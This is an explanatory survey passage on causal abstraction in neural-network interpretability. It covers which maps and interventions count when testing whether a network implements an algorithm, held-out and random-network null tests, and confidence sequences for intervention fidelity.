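Evidence from trained networks is mixed on whether they store variables linearly. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence encode the symbol in a vector's direction and the position in its size, so no linear subspace separates the two. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Sutter and colleagues count this as evidence against linearity, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can swap the whole plane.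 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

Curved arrangements matter more when a researcher moves activations gradually than when they swap them. The slide deck *CD3 Hack Friday 05 15 26* (2026) summarises experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues in which moving activations in a straight line cut across the inside of such a curve, and the model's output jumped between concepts that weren't neighbours. Moving activations along the curve gave smooth transitions. Swapping the whole plane avoids the problem because it inserts a point that a real input produced.

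If the linear hypothesis is wrong for a concept, a linear search will miss it, which may be one reason Dalton couldn't find the carry in written-out addition. A researcher who switches to a non-linear map may find the carry, but would have to show that the same map can't also find it in a random network.

### Which maps should an account of implementation allow?

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class C of permitted translations, which are invertible maps that re-describe a system's variables. A system implements a computation relative to C if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system under some translation in C. They accept that if C contains every invertible translation, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers.

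They illustrate how odd this can be with two circuits for the hierarchical equality task. One circuit computes B1, whether the first two inputs match, and B2, whether the last two match, and then compares B1 with B2. The other computes D1, whether the first two inputs match, and D2, the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. Its output copies D2, so D1 affects nothing. But if we describe the second circuit by D1 and by whether D1 equals D2, we get B1 and B2. To imitate setting B1 to 1, we have to fix D1 at 1 and also rewrite the rule for D2 so that it checks only the last two inputs.

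Most people would say that the second circuit doesn't run the first circuit's algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this intuition to our standards for good explanations. But the translation lets us reliably control the second circuit, and they find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer for a single system with a fixed set of inputs. They even read the theorem as a method for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm.

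That gives the recipe too much credit. In the altered XOR network, we can control the output through K only because we have already written the right answer into the map for each pair of inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard also point out that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty learning the required maps. They did have difficulty with the algorithm that copies the first vector, but RevNets learned maps for several other algorithms on random networks.

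Their stronger argument is that we usually want an explanation to predict new behaviour as well as account for what we have already seen. If a child can tell whether two pairs of faces and shapes show the same relation, and we say that the child compares two judgements of sameness, we expect the child to manage with arrows pointing up or down too. An algorithm supports such predictions only if the system has its own way of feeding new inputs into the same steps, so a map that needs a new entry for every new input can't help. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on variants of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

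They don't conclude that C should always contain only linear maps. The right class may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one task to another, so a claim of implementation is incomplete without a specified class. For example, the altered XOR network implements the copy model relative to all invertible maps but not relative to linear ones.

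## Which actions count as interventions, and when a claim can be refuted

People who agree on a class of maps can still disagree about whether someone has carried out a given intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, introduce the problem with an imaginary dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that A will keep its usual distribution if Omar sets B to 5. Omar's first attempt changes B without fixing its value, and Sofia asks him to try again. His second attempt makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1, and Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. On the third attempt, B is 5 and A keeps its usual distribution, and Sofia says she was right.

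No test could have refuted Sofia's prediction, because she accepts an action as "setting B" only if A keeps its usual distribution, which is what she predicted. Her prediction would have held under this rule even if B caused A.

### A reading that protects every model

Jørgensen and colleagues separate the causal model from the system it describes. Their models are causal Bayesian networks, which consist of a diagram of causes and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. An intervention replaces some of these distributions. An action is anything somebody can do to the system, and an interpretation is a rule for deciding which of the model's interventions, if any, an action counts as. A model is interventionally valid if every action that counts as an intervention has the effect the model predicts for that intervention.

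This definition suggests a natural interpretation under which every model that fits the undisturbed data is valid and no experiment can refute it. On this interpretation, an action counts as an intervention on certain variables if it gives them the distributions that the intervention specifies, leaves every other variable's distribution given its causes unchanged, and creates no dependency that the diagram rules out. Together these conditions fix the whole distribution, so an action meets them exactly when it has the effect the model predicts.

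The backward model of the XOR network, in which b = a XOR y, would escape refutation in this way. It failed earlier because it wrongly predicts that a and y are independent when we set b to 1. Under the circular interpretation, the action doesn't count as setting b, because it creates a dependency between a and y that the diagram rules out. Adding an arrow from a to y doesn't make the model refutable, because the same action then counts as an intervention on both b and y, and the model's prediction matches whatever happened.

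### Four reasonable requirements that lead to the circle

Jørgensen and colleagues list several desirable properties of an interpretation and prove that any interpretation with a particular four of them must be the circular one.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Matching | An action that produces exactly the distribution the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention |
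| One meaning | An action never counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results |
| Independence from the list | Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are on the list |
| No new dependencies | An action that creates a dependency the diagram rules out counts as no intervention |

(A fifth requirement, that an action give the intervened variables the right distribution, is one they never give up.)

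The four assumptions lead to circularity as follows. Suppose an action counts as some intervention d. Since the action creates no new dependencies, its result fits the diagram, so the model has some intervention e that predicts this result exactly, perhaps by changing every variable at once. We can add e to the list without affecting whether the action counts as d. By matching, the action also counts as e. But one action can't count as two interventions with different predictions, so d must also predict the actual result. An action can therefore count as an intervention only if that intervention's prediction is right. This argument covers every action that changes the distribution.

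To make a model refutable, we have to give up at least one requirement.

| Interpretation | Requirement it gives up | What can refute a model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: only interventions that cut variables off from their causes count | Matching | An action that cuts off some variables and merely alters how others respond |
| Single-variable: an action that changes several variables also counts as changing each one alone | One meaning | An action that changes several variables at once |
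| Simplest action: only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention counts | Matching and one meaning | A wrong prediction about the simplest action |
| Dependencies allowed: the circular rule without its last condition | No new dependencies | An action that creates a dependency the diagram rules out |

Under the last interpretation, setting b to 1 refutes the original backward model but not the version with the extra arrow, because that version rules out no dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues also construct an interpretation that depends on the list of interventions.

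The cholesterol example illustrates the perfect interpretation. Each unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A model that contains only total cholesterol fits the undisturbed data if each unit of the total raises the score by 0.5. An action that raises average LDL by 1 also raises the average total by 1, so it counts as an intervention on the total. The model predicts that the score will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2. Under the circular interpretation, a defender of the model could say that nobody had intervened on total cholesterol alone.

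The simplest-action interpretation depends on what "simple" means. Suppose a person can walk to one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, the nearest position gives a reward of −1 and the other two give +1. A model that records only the side predicts a reward of +1 on the left with probability 2/3. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, because the person then picks among the three positions at random. But if the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, the person always walks to the nearest position and gets −1, so the model is wrong. The measure of simplicity must also come from outside the model, since a measure based on the model would make the interpretation circular again.

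None of these interpretations is safe to apply without scrutiny. If the set of actions is large enough, the perfect and single-variable interpretations can rule out sensible models, because some action will usually affect more than one variable.

### Does τ-abstraction preserve validity?

Jørgensen and colleagues also argue that an abstraction can turn a valid model into an invalid one. Let X be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and let τ map these values to 00, 01, 10 and 11. The high-level model has two independent fair bits, Y1 and Y2, and the allowed low-level interventions set X to a chosen value. This is a τ-abstraction. Setting X to 1 makes both bits 0. Under the single-variable interpretation, this counts as setting Y2 to 0, so the model predicts that Y1 will still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, but Y1 is always 0.

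The example works only because of that interpretation. Beckers and Halpern's rule translates "set X to 1" as "set Y1 and Y2 to 0", and the model's prediction for this intervention is correct. So τ-abstraction's guarantee holds, but it covers only interventions translated with ω_τ. Someone given the high-level model without the translation can still make wrong predictions with it.

A translation between models specifies which high-level intervention corresponds to each low-level one, but not which actions carry out the low-level one. Adding a third, more detailed model would raise the same question about that model's interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues think that most applications of causal abstraction face this regress, but they name neural networks as an exception. A network is itself a causal model, and it is clear what it means to overwrite a unit's activation. That is why we could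 refute the backward model by supplying b = 1.

### Subspaces that earn their name by working

This exemption covers the network's own units. Extending the argument to learned subspaces is an inference from their work, not a claim they make.

In distributed alignment search, training adjusts a subspace of the network's activations until swapping in its values from another input gives the outputs that the high-level model predicts. Researchers then describe the swap as setting a high-level variable, such as the carry in an addition. They know which activations the swap overwrites, but it is doubtful whether overwriting them sets the carry, since during training a swap counts as setting the carry if it has the predicted effect.

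Defenders of a claim can explain away failures in the same way. Setting h1 to 1 on the input (1, 1) refuted the claim that h1 stores the count, but a defender might reply that this didn't set C to 1, because h2 still has the value that goes with a count of 2. This reply is fair if they said beforehand that C depends on both units, but circular if their only reason for saying so is the result.

Held-out tests remove some of the circularity. Fixing the subspace also determines which swaps count as interventions, so a prediction about a new pair of inputs can fail. In the altered XOR network, an unrestricted map could produce any outputs for the 12 swaps between different inputs. If we fit such a map on eight of the swaps, the fit doesn't determine the outputs for the other four. A map with an independent 50% chance of getting each of those four right would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting them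 all right.

Sutter and colleagues' experiment with new names showed that the strength of a held-out test depends on what is new about its inputs. A map for a rival algorithm may still pass such a test.

The evaluation can also become circular again if researchers use held-out scores to choose among many subspaces. Suppose we test 100 useless subspaces on 20 new pairs each, and each swap has a 50% chance of succeeding. If the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one subspace will score 75% or more. The subspace with the best score therefore needs another test on fresh pairs.

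Finally, a failed test refutes only the claim about the subspace researchers tested, and they can always look for another. To refute the claim that a suitable subspace exists, we need an argument that covers the whole class of maps, like the earlier proof about linear maps and the copy model.

### Stating assumptions and matching claims to evidence

Researchers should report such decisions if the meaning of a test depends on them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines how often they do. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support one causal explanation over its rivals. For example, a researcher who infers from a high IIA that a network implements an algorithm assumes that the search found a genuine alignment rather than an artefact of training.

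One coder assessed ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (networks that re-express activations as a few active features), causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, but six discussed some of them. None tested whether its assumptions were false, although three did a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three did so in part. The other two separated the score from the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods.

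Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They then had two people code 30 papers from titles, abstracts and basic publication details. Again, neither coder recorded a dedicated section in any paper. Lin and Liu consider this their most robust finding, but it adds little to the first audit, because coders who read only abstracts would rarely see such a section if it existed. Between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of an identification argument, depending on how disagreements were settled. The coders also agreed little on whether papers disclosed their assumptions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

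Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. If authors offer neither a test nor a sensitivity analysis for a core assumption, they should at least say what finding would count against it. This last requirement does the most to make a claim refutable. Without it, a list of assumptions could become the formality that Lin and Liu warn about.

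Joshi and colleagues ask whether the evidence is of the right kind. They use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question and illustrate them with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question about refusal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | A classifier reads refusal from the activations |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Refusal rates with and without the change |
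| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a given change have made it refuse? | A model of what stays fixed when the activations change |

Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. They had to assign everyday verbs such as "encodes" to levels, so the result partly depends on how they interpreted those verbs. They attribute the gaps between claims and evidence more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

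Counterfactual evidence is often easy to obtain at the level of a network's units, although they describe it as exceptionally difficult to obtain. We can rerun a deterministic network on the same input with one activation changed, as we did with h2 in the XOR network. If the network samples its answer, we can reuse the same random draw. Counterfactual evidence is harder to obtain for a high-level variable. To answer "would the model have refused if it had been more honest?", we first have to decide which change to the activations counts as more honesty.

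Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that researchers who want to use an explanation to repair a model need a stable causal unit, predictable effects when they intervene on it, and clear criteria for failure. In their view, many current explanations do not meet these requirements because the same intervention has different effects on similar inputs, or because several features seem to control the same behaviour.

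### Random networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many regions at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that interpretability researchers check for similar false discoveries by running their analyses on networks that can't contain the claimed mechanism.

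The procedure is a standard significance test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and record a score, such as IIA. They then randomise the network's weights B times, apply the whole method afresh to each random version, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks seldom score as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to meet the usual 5% standard. If a RevNet scores 100% on the trained network and on all 20 random ones, p is 21/21 = 1, and the score provides no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

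The paper applies the test to probes. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The paper also used probes to predict the location of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The word embeddings already contained much of this information (R² of about 0.45), and random layers reduced it to about 0.38. The trained network's later layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had improved the predictions, but by less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

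The choice of null hypothesis determines what a comparison tests. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all. Randomising one block tests whether that block matters, and keeping the embeddings while randomising the rest, as in the Pythia experiment, tests what the later layers add. None of these comparisons can distinguish two algorithms that a trained network might have learned. Testing whether a method can tell And-Or from And-Or-And requires a comparison network that solves the task with the other algorithm, like the ones Sutter and colleagues trained.

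### Error bounds that survive repeated checking

Researchers often check the results while a test is running and stop when the score seems convincing. With ordinary confidence intervals, this pushes the error rate above the stated rate, because those intervals are valid only when researchers choose the number of trials in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (CIF) instead uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often researchers check and whenever they stop.

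The target is an average score θ, between 0 and 1, over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. After n trials, the method gives an interval C_n, with the guarantee that

P(θ is in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

For δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that none of the intervals, from the first trial onwards, misses the true value. The simplest way to achieve this is to divide the permitted error among all possible stopping points. The interval after n trials extends from the observed average by

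b_n = √( log(2/δ_n) / (2n) ), where δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

The values of δ_n add up to δ. After 5,000 trials, b_n is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for the same kind of interval with a fixed number of trials.

A second version gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It uses a hypothetical gambler who bets against each candidate value of θ. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The method therefore excludes any candidate against which the gambler reaches that multiple. In a simulation that stopped as soon as an interval excluded a chosen value, nominal 90% intervals contained the true value in 93% of 500 runs.

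CIF also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided they mix these with draws from the original distribution and reweight the results. This approach estimates the same quantity, but it didn't save time in the main comparisons. One such sampler needed a median of 118 trials to show that a score was below 0.70, while ordinary sampling needed 88.

The main experiments tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each version kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each remaining unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, no version reached an accuracy of 0.90, and the best scored 0.689. When the chance was 10%, several versions passed, including one that kept 256 randomly chosen units. The best scored 0.990, and the betting method certified that its accuracy was at least 0.90 after 64 trials, compared with 1,141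 for the simpler bound. Five circuits in GPT-2 Small, with between 3 and 13 attention heads, were tested on working out which of two people receives something, and all passed a threshold of 0.90 within 118 trials.

These results show that a certificate doesn't settle which explanation is right, because CIF makes the estimate of a score reliable, but the score may be the wrong one. For the false claim that h1 stores the count, we calculate that the simpler bound would certify an IIA of at least 95% after roughly 7,500 swaps when each input bit is 1 a tenth of the time. With uniform bits, it would rule out an IIA of 90% after about 160 swaps. Both certificates would be correct, because they concern different input distributions.

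### What to fix before the test

If a test fails, a defender of the claim can say that the researchers used the wrong map, didn't really carry out the intervention, chose unusual inputs or required too close a fit. If it passes, a critic can say that another model would have passed too. Each objection concerns a choice that researchers need to make before seeing the result, and each choice can reverse a verdict on the XOR network.

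| Choice | What happens if it stays open |
|---|---|
| Class of maps | On the altered network, the copy model scores 100% with unrestricted maps but at most 75% with linear ones |
| Set of interventions | The OR/AND model passes all six combinations of ordinary hidden values but fails when h1 = 5 and h2 = 1 |
| Input distribution | The claim that h1 stores the count scores 69% or 98.8% |
| Tolerance | The probabilistic OR/AND model has a worst-case error of 0.262, so it passes at 0.3 and fails at 0.1 |
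| Rival models | Swapping the direction (1, −2) gives the count model 100%, but a model that records only whether C = 1 also scores 100% |

Fixing the set of interventions includes fixing the rule for what counts as one, and we must be able to apply that rule without knowing the outcome of the swap. For example, we can require that the swapped-in value be one that some input produces, but we can't require that the swap leave the rest of the computation intact if the outcome is our only way to tell whether it did.

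Researchers can still search freely for a subspace, discard failures and revise the algorithm, as long as they then freeze their choices and test them on inputs they did not use in the search.

A complete specification of the claim that h1 stores the count could use a map that reads C from h1 alone, with no change of coordinates, and interventions that replace h1 with its value on another input. The base and source inputs would each have C = 0, 1 and 2 equally often. The claim would fail if IIA were below 90%, and its rival would be the OR/AND model, with O in h1 and N in h2. Under this specification, the count claim scores 67% and fails, while the rival correctly predicts the thresholded output for all nine combinations of base and source counts.
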